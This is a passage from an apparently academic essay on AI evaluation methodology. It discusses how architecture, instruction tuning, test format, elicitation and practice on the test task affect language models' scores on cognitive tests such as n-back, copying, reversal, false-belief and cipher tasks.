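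By this standard, a reasoning model that answers correctly after writing down who saw what shouldn't lose credit just because people usually do this without notes. If it also succeeds with true beliefs, unfamiliar settings and decisions about what to do, it has the ability when it is allowed to write notes. Whether a remaining weakness matters depends on what people will use the model for. A model that fails only when objects are in plain view might be adequate for discussing novels, but less so for controlling a robot in a kitchen with glass cupboards.

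## Do test results carry over to systems with a different architecture?

A system's architecture limits which methods it can use to pass a test. To repeat a list of digits, for example, a model has to remember them only if it can't look back at the list. Evidence that a test works for one architecture may therefore not hold for another.

Systems with different architectures can get different scores on a test even if it measures the same thing in each, just as a kitchen scale gives different readings for flour and sugar but measures weight in both cases. Better evidence that a test measures different things comes from changing it slightly. If the change affects which of two systems scores higher, as reversing the digits did for models and people, and chance can't explain the result, the test probably doesn't work the same way in both.

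### Four ways of handling information

Most current language models are transformers, which can refer back to earlier text as they process each new word. A mechanism called attention compares the current position in the text with earlier ones and takes information from those that match best. The model's record of the text grows with every word, so longer texts need more memory.

A recurrent network reads a text once and carries forward a state of fixed size, which it updates after every word. Because the state can't grow, storing new information eventually means overwriting old information. State-space models, such as Mamba, are a newer family that also carry forward a fixed-size state.

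A diffusion language model can write the words of an answer in any order, not just from left to right. It starts with an answer that is all blanks and predicts every missing word at once. It keeps its highest-confidence predictions, blanks out the rest and predicts again, until no blanks are left.

A recurrent-depth model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Whoever runs the model can choose the number of repetitions.

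These designs overlap. LLaDA, a diffusion model, and Huginn, a recurrent-depth model, both consist of transformer layers, so knowing that a model is a transformer is of limited use in predicting how it will handle a test.

### Comparing letters in the n-back task

In the *n*-back task, people compare each letter in a sequence with the one *n* places earlier. In the 2-back version, the third letter of K, T, K is a match. Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave this task to GPT-3.5, using 50 sequences for each value of *n* from one to three. Each sequence had 24 letters, eight of which were matches.

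They scored the answers with a measure that corrects for a tendency to report too many matches:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A test-taker who spots 69% of the matches and wrongly reports a match for 31% of the other letters has a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5), or 1. Gong and colleagues treated a d′ of about 1 as the limit of working memory. GPT-3.5 fell to roughly that level at 3-back, where people also do much worse. Gong and colleagues suggested that the model's limit might come from its architecture.

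In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis repeated the experiment with eight models, all of them transformers. They told each model to name the letter from *n* places back as well as judge whether it matched, which revealed what the model was comparing. These are the shares of letters that four of the models named correctly:

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
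|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Transformer architecture can't explain why one model scored 9% at 2-back and another scored 99%, but the models' errors suggest a better explanation. Qwen 1.5 14B nearly always named the letter one place back, whatever the instructions, so it was doing the wrong task. Gemma 2 27B started correctly at 2-back, but halfway through the sequence it was giving more 1-back answers than 2-back ones. When Hu and Lewis filled the earlier conversation with 1-back answers, the model became more likely to keep giving them. It had trouble sticking to the task, which is different from being unable to hold enough letters in memory.

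Llama 3.1 70B still named 57% of the letters correctly at 10-back. It judged correctly whether letters matched 72% of the time, only five points more than a model would get by always answering "different". After practice examples that became gradually harder, its accuracy rose to 72% for naming letters and 85% for judging matches.

Models with the same architecture can also reach similar scores through different internal processes. In Qwen 2 72B, which did well on the task, one attention unit directed an average of 72% of its attention to the correct earlier letter. The highest average for any unit in Llama 3.1 70B was under 9%, although that model was more accurate. Hu and Lewis say this puzzles them.

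Neither n-back study tested a recurrent or state-space model. Storage shouldn't be a problem for such a model at 3-back, because it only has to keep the last three letters. The 20 letters that Gong and colleagues used allow 8,000 possible combinations, so 13 bits are enough to store any one of them. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has 32,000 bits. A failure at 3-back would therefore be weak evidence that either kind of model had run out of memory.

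### Copying longer texts

A long list is a harder test for a model with a fixed-size state. Suppose the state has 10 bits, so it can take 1,024 different values. There are 1,000 lists of three digits, and the model could in principle keep them all apart. But there are 10,000 lists of four digits, so it can repeat at most 1,024 of them correctly, about 10%, however well its developers train it. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove the general result. If a model has |S| possible states and has to copy a random list of *L* symbols from an alphabet of *D*, then

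error rate ≥ 1 − |S| / *D*ᴸ

A transformer doesn't have this limit because its record grows with the list. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a small two-layer transformer can copy very long random strings. It finds where the last few symbols it wrote appear in the original, then outputs the symbol that comes next.

These proofs don show what a model learns in practice, so the researchers trained transformers and Mamba models, with about 160 million parameters each, to copy strings of letters. The transformers learned to do this from about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, every model could copy strings of that length. As the strings got longer than that, the accuracy of Mamba and of an older, smaller recurrent network dropped to zero almost immediately, while the accuracy of the transformers fell gradually.

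Jelassi and colleagues also compared existing Pythia transformers and Mamba models, which had similar sizes, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the same training text and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text, but the smallest transformer beat the largest Mamba model at finding a phone number in a list of at least 70 names.

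This result shows that scores differ between architectures, and because the models were matched, the difference probably comes from the design. In another experiment, which bears on what the task measures, they trained small models to find a short sequence in a string and give the symbols that follow it. When the sequence to look for came after the string, the transformers did well on strings longer than those in training and the fixed-state models did badly. When it came first, the fixed-state models handled longer strings perfectly and beat two of the transformer variants, but not a third with a position system designed for copying.

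That reversal is hard to explain if the task measures one ability in the same way in both designs. When the question comes before the string, a model can ignore everything irrelevant to it and needs very little memory. Similarly, a person listening to a phone book being read aloud will find the task much easier if they hear the name before the list. Moving the question to the front therefore turns a memory test into a search test for people and state-space models, while a transformer can search in either case.

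Transformers and Mamba also make errors for different reasons. A transformer that copies by matching recent symbols can go wrong when a passage repeats, because it may continue from the wrong occurrence. The trained transformer's accuracy stayed about the same when the string contained a repeated sequence of up to four symbols, and began to fall at five. Shuffling the words of ordinary text, which makes the text harder to compress, reduced Mamba's accuracy more. After shuffling, the largest Mamba model couldn't copy any of the 300-token strings.

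Mamba's copying score still doesn't measure the size of its memory. Jelassi and colleagues point out that the large models' states potentially had enough bits to store the texts they failed to copy. The models may not have learned to use that space for exact wording. A low digit-span score in such a model could likewise reflect what it had learned to keep rather than how much it could hold.

### Facts learned in one direction

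A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained to predict the next word often can't do this.

"The Reversal Curse" trained GPT-3 further on invented facts about celebrities, which it couldn't have seen before, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed a piece called *Abyssal Melodies*. Thirty of the facts gave the description first and 30 gave the name first, each in 30 wordings. When GPT-3 had learned the description first, it gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When it had learned the name first, it was right 50% of the time in the trained direction and 0% in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

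Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parents it had named correctly, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though the researchers counted an answer as correct if any of ten attempts succeeded. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what was in the training data and the model may have avoided some questions about private individuals.

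GPT-4 could infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact was in the prompt, so the failure concerns facts stored during training. A quiz that asks for the capital of a country therefore tests something narrower in such a model than in most people. A correct answer doesn't show that the model could also name the country when given the capital, although it has probably seen facts about capitals in both orders many times.

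A diffusion model can learn to fill in a blank from the words on either side of it. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA by hiding a random share of the words in each text, anywhere from none to all, and having the model predict the hidden words. To test whether this training avoids the reversal curse, they used 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, giving models one line and asking for the line after or before it.

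| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

Nie and colleagues write that LLaDA beat both other models by a large margin in the reverse direction. That seems too strong for Qwen. If we treat the answers as independent samples, LLaDA's lead over Qwen of 4.4 percentage points is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Its lead over GPT-4o is about 2.6 standard errors. LLaDA's scores in the two directions are closer together mainly because it did much worse than the other models at giving the next line.

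The ranking of LLaDA and GPT-4o reverses with the direction of the question, but the comparison doesn't isolate architecture. The other two models had much more training data and computation, and nobody outside the companies knows how often each poem appeared in that data. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, attributes LLaDA's success to its ability to generate text in both directions. But LLaDA also has a different training objective, and in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to training objectives, particularly next-word prediction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on texts in both normal and reversed order, leaving parts such as names intact, which made the models far better at reversal tasks. If ordinary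 language models can learn to do this from different training, the reversal curse isn't simply a limit of their architecture.

In a better-matched comparison, Nie and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with a billion parameters, on the same data. In larger pairs, the two models differed slightly in size. The two kinds of model did about equally well overall on six standard benchmarks. Those results alone would give no reason to suspect that they recall a poem differently.

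Diffusion also complicates grammar tests that compare the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence. An ordinary language model gives those probabilities directly, but LLaDA gives only a lower bound on each, which the evaluator has to estimate by repeatedly hiding different words.

Bounds on log probabilities can rank two sentences in the wrong order. Suppose the true log probabilities are −20 for the correct sentence and −21 for the incorrect one, but the bounds are −23 and −22. The model gives the correct sentence the higher probability, but that sentence has the lower bound. An evaluator using this method would need to check that the bounds are close enough to the true values for a comparison to be meaningful.

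### More computation before an answer

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that, unlike an ordinary transformer, can do more or less processing before each word. Two layers turn the input into an internal state, a block of four layers updates this state as many times as the evaluator chooses, and two more layers turn it into a prediction. With 32 repetitions, the input passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers, although the model contains only eight.

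Millière and Rathkopf show how the number of repetitions changes Huginn's answer to one item from WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two options per question. In the item, someone tries to make small lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but needs larger jars because either the "jars" or the "glow sticks" were too big. Huginn ranks "jars" higher after a few repetitions, but after more it ranks "glow sticks" higher, which is correct. Millière and Rathkopf attribute the early error to limited computation and treat the later answer as evidence that the model already had the ability.

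A single item is weak evidence, since with two options a model will sometimes switch to the right answer by luck. Across the whole WinoGrande test, the extra repetitions improved Huginn's accuracy slightly, from 55.2% with four repetitions to 59.4% with 32. Guessing would yield 50%.

They made a bigger difference on other tests. Geiping and colleagues measured the model early in training, after 180 billion tokens, and again after about 800 billion:

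| Test | 1 repetition, early | 1 repetition, late | 32 repetitions, early | 32 repetitions, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 54.1% | 47.1% | 80.6% | 93.5% |
| WinoGrande | 53.8% | 49.4% | 52.9% | 59.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 34.8% |

An evaluator who allowed the model only one repetition would conclude that further training had made it worse at science questions, but with 32 repetitions they would conclude that it had become much better. Its developers trained it with about 32 repetitions on average, so a low score after only one mostly reflects an unfinished computation.

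For a fair comparison of architectures, Geiping and colleagues also trained a model with the same layers and data as Huginn that used the middle block only once. It therefore did far less computation per word. After the same 180 billion tokens, this model scored 73.2% on the science questions and 1.8% on the mathematics, below Huginn's early scores with 32 repetitions. The experiment shows that repeating the layers helps, but not that it helps more than spending the same computation on a larger model.

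The number of repetitions measures how long the model's prediction takes to settle. It may not show how hard a question is for the model, as psychologists often use reaction time to judge for people. Geiping and colleagues let the model stop once its prediction had almost ceased to change, and it took about 3.5 more repetitions on average for moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. But a model can also stop quickly because it has settled on a wrong answer. This must have happened often, since the model scored 31% overall on MMLU, the source of these questions, and guessing would give 25%.

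Forbidding a chain of thought limits an ordinary transformer to a single pass before it answers. Huginn could still repeat its internal steps many times, with no written working for the evaluator to read, so the same rule produces a different test. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes another model that repeats its layers, and notes that the repetitions, unlike written steps, don't take up the context window. For these models, a score means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of repetitions, and preferably tests the model at several different numbers.

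### Letters and pictures

Models also receive test material in a different form than people do. A person who counts the r's in "strawberry" can look at the letters. A language model might receive the word as two tokens, such as "straw" and "berry", each represented by a number. Its input doesn't show the individual letters, so a spelling test partly measures what the model has learned about how each token is spelled.

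A model that reads one character at a time receives each letter, so the same question mostly tests counting. An evaluator could make the test more similar for the two models by putting spaces between the letters, since many tokenisers would then treat each letter separately. Counting could still be an obstacle, as it may have been in the letter-string analogies.

Pictures raise a similar problem. A vision-language model converts an image into numbers that it processes together with text. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did on 51 visual tests with 1,586 images. Clinicians use 29 of the tests, and the rest come from experimental psychology. Published human results already existed for 24 tests, and the researchers recruited 60 people to supply comparison data for the other 27.

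Clinicians usually treat a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a significant impairment. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude were impaired on 18 of the 50 tests with suitable norms, and Gemini on 16. If scores followed a normal curve, a healthy person would score that low on about one test in 50. The models had particular difficulty comparing the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles, and recognising overlapping shapes. They matched or beat people at naming ordinary objects.

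In a patient, such tests help to locate a problem. Clinicians think of vision as a series of stages, in which the brain picks out edges and sizes before it recognises an object, so they might well expect a patient who has serious trouble with the simpler tasks to have trouble with objects too. But the models recognised objects even though they couldn't do many of the simpler tasks, so in a model, a low score on line lengths doesn't imply a fault at an early stage that everything else depends on.

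The low scores may not come from the part of the model that processes images. The researchers cite work on open models in which the image component contained enough information about such relations, but the text component couldn't use it properly. They also suspect the training data, because web captions seldom describe the relative length of two lines. They explicitly don't claim that transformers can't pass the tests. This is a reason to be cautious about the Wechsler picture puzzles, where Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspected a limit in the architecture.

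The test format may explain some of the contrast between simple and complex vision. Most naming tasks were in the object-recognition tests, while the simpler visual tests often required the models to compare several images. A model that is bad at comparing images would do badly on those tests whatever the images showed. The test with overlapping letters avoids this problem, because the models named the same kinds of letters well when they did not overlap. One of the batteries also had only five items per test, so a single mistake lowered the score by 20 percentage points. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may have different weaknesses.

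### Testing several architectures with one battery

How much these differences matter depends partly on what a score is for. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Google DeepMind framework that compares AI systems with people on ten broad abilities, including perception, memory and reasoning. The framework measures what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. If a model can't find a phone number in a long list, that result is useful to someone who needs the number, whatever caused the failure.

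But Burnell and colleagues also want tasks that isolate one ability, so that a low score points to a specific weakness. Whether a task does this depends on how the system works. The phone-book task may isolate memory in a state-space model, but in a transformer it tests whether attention finds the right line. If both scores counted towards "memory", developers might try to enlarge the memory of a transformer that already has the whole list available.

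Comparing architectures properly would require giving the same cognitive tests to models with different designs but similar sizes, training data and computation. Jelassi and colleagues came close with Pythia and Mamba, but tested only copying and retrieval. Gong and colleagues gave a psychological task only to existing language models, as did Hu and Lewis. The LLaDA and Huginn papers mainly used standard AI benchmarks.

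A useful battery would include versions of each task that are difficult for different designs. For memory, an evaluator could vary the length of a list, the number of repeated passages and whether the question comes before or after the list. She could run each version several times on models that differ only in their random starting point, since any two models may differ by chance. If longer lists lowered every design's score and the ranking stayed the same, she could reasonably treat the scores as measures of a shared ability. If each design had trouble with a different change, she should report the results separately instead of adding them up.

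## Do test results carry over to systems trained in a different way?

Two models with the same architecture and number of parameters can get opposite results on a test because their developers trained them differently. Psychologists who study animals have a similar problem, so before they interpret an animal's score, they ask what training it has had and how well it knows the apparatus. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) applies this reasoning to AI agents that take tests modelled on animal experiments. If two agents differ in both their learning algorithm and the tasks they practised on, researchers can't tell from a gap between their scores which difference mattered.

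Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because some developers publish both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. The two versions have the same architecture and size and share most of their training, so researchers can give both the same test and see what the later training changed.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, made this comparison with second-order false beliefs, where one person has a view about what another wrongly believes. In a typical item, Ben thinks a cup is blue, and Anna knows that it is red. The model has to complete the sentence "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is", and the right answer is blue. Both colours appear in the text and the order of the clauses varies at random, so repeating the last colour doesn't work. A model guessing between the two colours would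 score 50%.

The researchers gave each open model 200 items. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B got 9% right, and the instruction-tuned version got 94%. Base models failed at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters failed too.

A score of 9% is so far below chance that the base model can't have been guessing. It usually gave the cup's real colour. Steele and colleagues then tried to get better answers from base models without training them further. Worked examples barely helped. The 7B model reached 11%, and a 14B model reached 37%, with answers that depended on the order of the clauses. Both base models answered every question correctly when given a scaffold, a piece of text that leads the model through the intermediate steps, from what Ben believes to what Anna thinks about that belief. A shorter scaffold, which gave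 the two steps but no rule for choosing the answer, worked almost as well.

Steele and colleagues conclude, as a preliminary result, that the base models already had the capacity and that the plain sentence failed to bring it out. But in these items, what Anna thinks Ben thinks always matches what Ben thinks, so a model could get full marks by ignoring Anna and answering the easier question about Ben. A scaffold that starts with Ben's belief might encourage this. The objection also applies to the tuned model's 94%. An evaluator could rule out this shortcut by adding that Ben, unknown to Anna, saw someone paint the cup red. Ben would then think the cup is red, but Anna would still think he thinks it is blue. The researchers did use a three-colour item that separates the two questions, but they got usable results on it from only one model, the 14B base model.

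The test format also seems to have contributed to the jump from 9% to 94%. When the tuned 7B model had to complete a plain sentence instead of replying to a chat message, its second-order answers were close to chance. The 94% was therefore presumably measured in the chat format, in which case the two scores differ in format as well as training.

Even tuned models that passed on one kind of story didn't always pass on another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on the first kind of item but only 57 to 65% on stories about an object that somebody had moved. It mostly answered by position, and its accuracy differed by 60 to 70 percentage points depending on which place the story mentioned first. The tuned Qwen model scored 97% on the same stories.

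### The same stories for many models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found much less difference between base and tuned models. They tested 41 open-weight models on 192 ordinary false-belief passages, made from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. The character sees the object being moved in half of the passages and is away in the other half. Half of the passages end with a phrase like "John thinks the book is in the", and half end with an action, such as John looking for the book. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two possible places.

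Only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The average score was 56.4% and the best was 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. Scores rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning made no significant difference.

Testing with an unfinished sentence might be unfair to models that have learned to answer questions, so Trott and colleagues retested the 21 tuned models with a question in each model's own chat format. The average rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve. The format therefore explains little of the gap between these models and people. But the researchers still wrote the start of the answer and compared the same two words, so the models had no chance to reason in writing.

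An average over all the stories can also hide changes that cancel out. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 models and analysed the kinds of story separately. These are their results for OLMo 2, a family with public training data, at the end of its first stage of training and before any instruction tuning:

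| Size | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, action | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29.2% | 25.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| 7B | 56.2% | 4.2% | 68.8% | 100% |
| 13B | 93.8% | 54.2% | 18.8% | 89.6% |
| 32B | 97.9% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 75.0% |

The 13B model got nearly all the false-belief stories right and most of the true-belief stories wrong, but only when the sentence contained "thinks". o1-preview had shown the same pattern of errors on ParaphrasedToMi. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" makes models more likely to choose the place where the object isn't. People tend to say "Alex thinks Bo went to the store" when they doubt that Bo went or know that Bo didn't, and otherwise say "knows". Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also made their human participants more likely to choose the place where the object isn't, and that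 the effect was about as strong as in a typical model.

To test this explanation, Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured how the word changed the internal activity of one tuned OLMo model. They then added that difference to the model's activity while it processed stories that ended with an action. The model's accuracy went up for false beliefs and down for true ones, as the explanation predicts.

Later training changed how much the wording mattered. On false-belief stories, models did worse when the sentence described an action, but instruction tuning reduced this disadvantage. The disadvantage was larger in reasoning models than in base models, by a factor of about three in the odds of a correct answer, although the uncertainty is wide (roughly 1.3 to 7). Reasoning training also reduced accuracy on true beliefs. The researchers scored all the models by next-word probabilities, so the reasoning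 models couldn't write out their reasoning. Their scores show how the training affected their immediate answers, but people normally let these models reason before answering.

For OLMo 2, instruction tuning and the stages after it somewhat improved performance on false-belief tests but either didn't change performance on true-belief tests or made it worse. This may be why Trott and colleagues saw no overall effect of tuning.

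### Did the training add an ability?

Further training could have given the Qwen model a new ability, made it use one it already had, or taught it to handle the test format. A single pair of scores is compatible with all three explanations.

If tuning created the ability, no fair prompt should bring it out in the base model, and the tuned model should contain a mechanism that the base model lacks. Steele and colleagues looked for one by swapping small parts of a model's internal activity between stories. When they copied the right part from a story in which Anna believes the cup is red into one in which she believes it is blue, the model's answer changed to red. For simple beliefs like this one, the tuned model used essentially the same part as the base model, which suggests that tuning didn't create it. They didn't make the same comparison for second-order beliefs, where the scores differed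 most.

Worked examples provide some evidence about what smaller base models can do. With four examples, a 3B base model reached 87% at inferring what a character believed from what the character saw. On stories in which a belief conflicted with the facts, four examples raised the 7B base model to 95% but led the 3B model to answer according to the order of the clauses. So the examples didn't enable every model to pass every test, and the 3B model could probably infer a belief from what a character saw but couldn't separate a belief from the facts.

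If tuning mainly teaches the format, training on unrelated questions should help as much as training on questions about beliefs. A researcher could test this by training one copy of a base model to follow instructions, with no material about what people think, and another copy on stories about beliefs, with no instructions or questions. The researcher would then give both copies the test as a plain sentence and as a chat message. If only the first copy improved, and only in the chat format, it would be hard to argue that the training had taught it anything about beliefs. None of the three false-belief studies includes this experiment, so the evidence that tuning reveals an existing ability is fairly good for simple beliefs and weak for second-order ones.

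### Practice with the type of task

Developers can also train a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses without including any of its questions. They might add multiple-choice questions from other sources, or choose the training text by checking which mixture produces the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Unlike contamination, it isn't misconduct in their view, and searching the training data for leaked questions wouldn't reveal it.

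They tested 56 base models on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then. To compare old and new models that had used the same amount of computation in training, they fitted this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in training and c is the point at which models start to beat chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal training computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found an advantage of 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

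Then they gave every model the same practice before testing it again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on each benchmark. Models also moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings and 4.8 in the MMLU rankings, and one moved by 21.

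The researchers also produced the effect deliberately by giving practice to only one group of older models. That group scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without practice. When both groups then practised, the difference nearly disappeared.

For MMLU, there is good evidence that the newer models were mainly better at the multiple-choice format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left out the list of options and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, the newer models no longer had a significant lead. Evaluators usually score HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and ARC Challenge, a set of school questions unrelated to the visual puzzles called ARC, by probabilities. Newer models had no significant advantage on these two tests until the researchers rewrote them as multiple choice.

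The newer models' lead in mathematics is harder to attribute to format, because working through 600,000 problems may well teach a model mathematics. If one student has taken a course and another hasn't, equal marks after both have taken it don't show that they were equally good before. The 19.1-point lead may therefore have included real mathematical ability. The adjusted score measures how well a model does after standard training, which is useful to a developer who plans to train it further but less useful to somebody who wants to know what the model can do now.

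The objection is more serious for many cognitive tests. Thousands of practice stories about false beliefs could teach a model the shortcut of expecting people to be wrong. It would be safer to have the model practise the format on other content, such as questions about where objects are in stories where nobody has a false belief. This might work, since practice with the MMLU training questions also removed the newer models' lead on the rewritten HellaSwag and ARC questions. But the method needs a lot of training, and an evaluator can't always train a commercial model.

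### The effect of learning to predict text

Training can also influence performance on tasks that seem to have little to do with it. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that models trained on next-word prediction should be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text, even if its probability is irrelevant to the task. One test used a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding takes the same steps for every message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, and 13% when it was improbable.

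According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), the prediction came from a Bayesian analysis of next-word prediction. Bayes' rule shows why the probability of the answer might matter:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

A system that decodes perfectly gives every wrong answer a zero for fit with the coded letters, so it makes no difference how common each answer is in ordinary text. A system that is unsure about some letters relies partly on how common the answers are. Suppose the coded letters fit the correct answer nine times as well as they fit a rival. If the rival is 20 times as common in ordinary text, the correct answer gets a probability of only 9/(9 + 20), or 31%. If the correct answer is 20 times as common as the rival, it gets over 99%.

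This effect persisted in o1-preview, a model trained to reason. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It often did much better than older models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning before giving an improbable answer.

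Older models had also done worse on rare versions of familiar tasks, and here the change was larger. o1-preview got 100% right when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, which is a much rarer task. But it used far more tokens for the rare version, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed that it was harder. The gap in accuracy came back when McCoy and colleagues made other tasks harder. For example, when all the words began with the same letter, the model was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

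One of the affected tasks was reversing a list of words, which resembles the backward part of a digit span test. A model's score on such a test depends partly on how natural the reversed list sounds, so an evaluator should vary this before attributing errors to memory.

### How long a finding remains useful

Some findings about language models become outdated quickly. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's models problems that invite a quick wrong answer. As the models got larger, they made more of the mistakes that people make. The ChatGPT models that came next reversed this trend and mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers kept them from writing out their reasoning.

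The earlier finding may still apply to base models. Hu and Frank found in 2024 that larger base models preferred the tempting answer to trick questions, even though ChatGPT had already stopped doing so. If the finding does still apply, a result from an old base model may be a better guide to a new base model than to a tuned model released in the same month. It isn't clear why ChatGPT stopped. Its training may have made it more careful in general, or may have included many problems of this kind.

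Other studies also find that human-like errors vary by model and task, so a claim that "language models share human biases" is of little use without the names of both. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most of the models' wrong answers weren't the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, but only in 21.7% of cases. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini misjudged how common certain words are, as people do. But on a logic puzzle where people tend to look only for evidence that confirms a rule, the models beat the human group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian.

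A finding is more likely to hold in later models when researchers have traced it to something those models share. McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect that the probability of an answer would still matter in o1-preview, since its training probably included a lot of next-word prediction. It did still matter, although the scores changed. The effect of the word "thinks" also appeared during OLMo 2's first stage of training, so it is worth looking for in any model that learned from similar text. The effect might disappear with a different mixture of text or much more reinforcement learning.

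If a 7B model passes a sound test, that remains proof that a model of that size can pass it, but if every current model fails, a later one might still pass. Researchers can recheck old results when the model is still available, which is one reason Trott and colleagues used open-weight models in their follow-up to a 2023 study. That study tested a single OpenAI model, which the company has since withdrawn.

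## How much does a score depend on prompts, tools and the effort put into elicitation?

A model can also get very different scores on the same test even without new training, because evaluators can change how they give the test. A statement such as "the model scored 60%" is therefore incomplete without the test conditions. We can write a score as S(m, c), where *m* is the model and *c* is the conditions: the prompt, worked examples, tools, computation and any further training by the evaluator.

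If an evaluator tries a set of conditions C, the best result is

S*(m, C) = max S(m, c), for all *c* in C

Leaving chance aside, the highest score across the conditions tested is one the model can reach. The model may be able to score higher, because testing more conditions can raise the maximum but never lower it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the score that better elicitation would obtain. Nobody can measure the whole gap, since that would mean trying everything, but each improvement shows that the gap was at least that large.

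*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a model that did far better on a computer security test than in earlier tests when it was given a new harness from an effort called Project Naptime. It exploited 71% of a set of software vulnerabilities at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The paper concludes that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a system can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been optimal. Evaluations can't prove such a limit, but a failure after a long and varied search is much better evidence of one than a failure on the first prompt.

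### Which conditions belong in the set?

The right test conditions depend on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether instruction tuning changes a model's grasp of false beliefs has to keep everything else the same, including the amount of computation.

A company that wants to know how well a model will serve its staff should consider the conditions in which they will use it. Suppose the model gets 90% of questions right with an expert's prompt and 60% with a plain one, and one employee in ten writes prompts like an expert. The model can reach 90%, but the company should expect an average of 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 60 = 63%, because most of its staff will write plain prompts.

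In a safety assessment, a model's maximum score matters most, because a single capable criminal could do the damage. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as finding the score a model could reach with as much prompting, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use. Such effort often includes repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others, ten attempts have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one success. The extra attempts only help someone who can recognise the successful one, which a student with ten different answers to an exam question may not be able to do.

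### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

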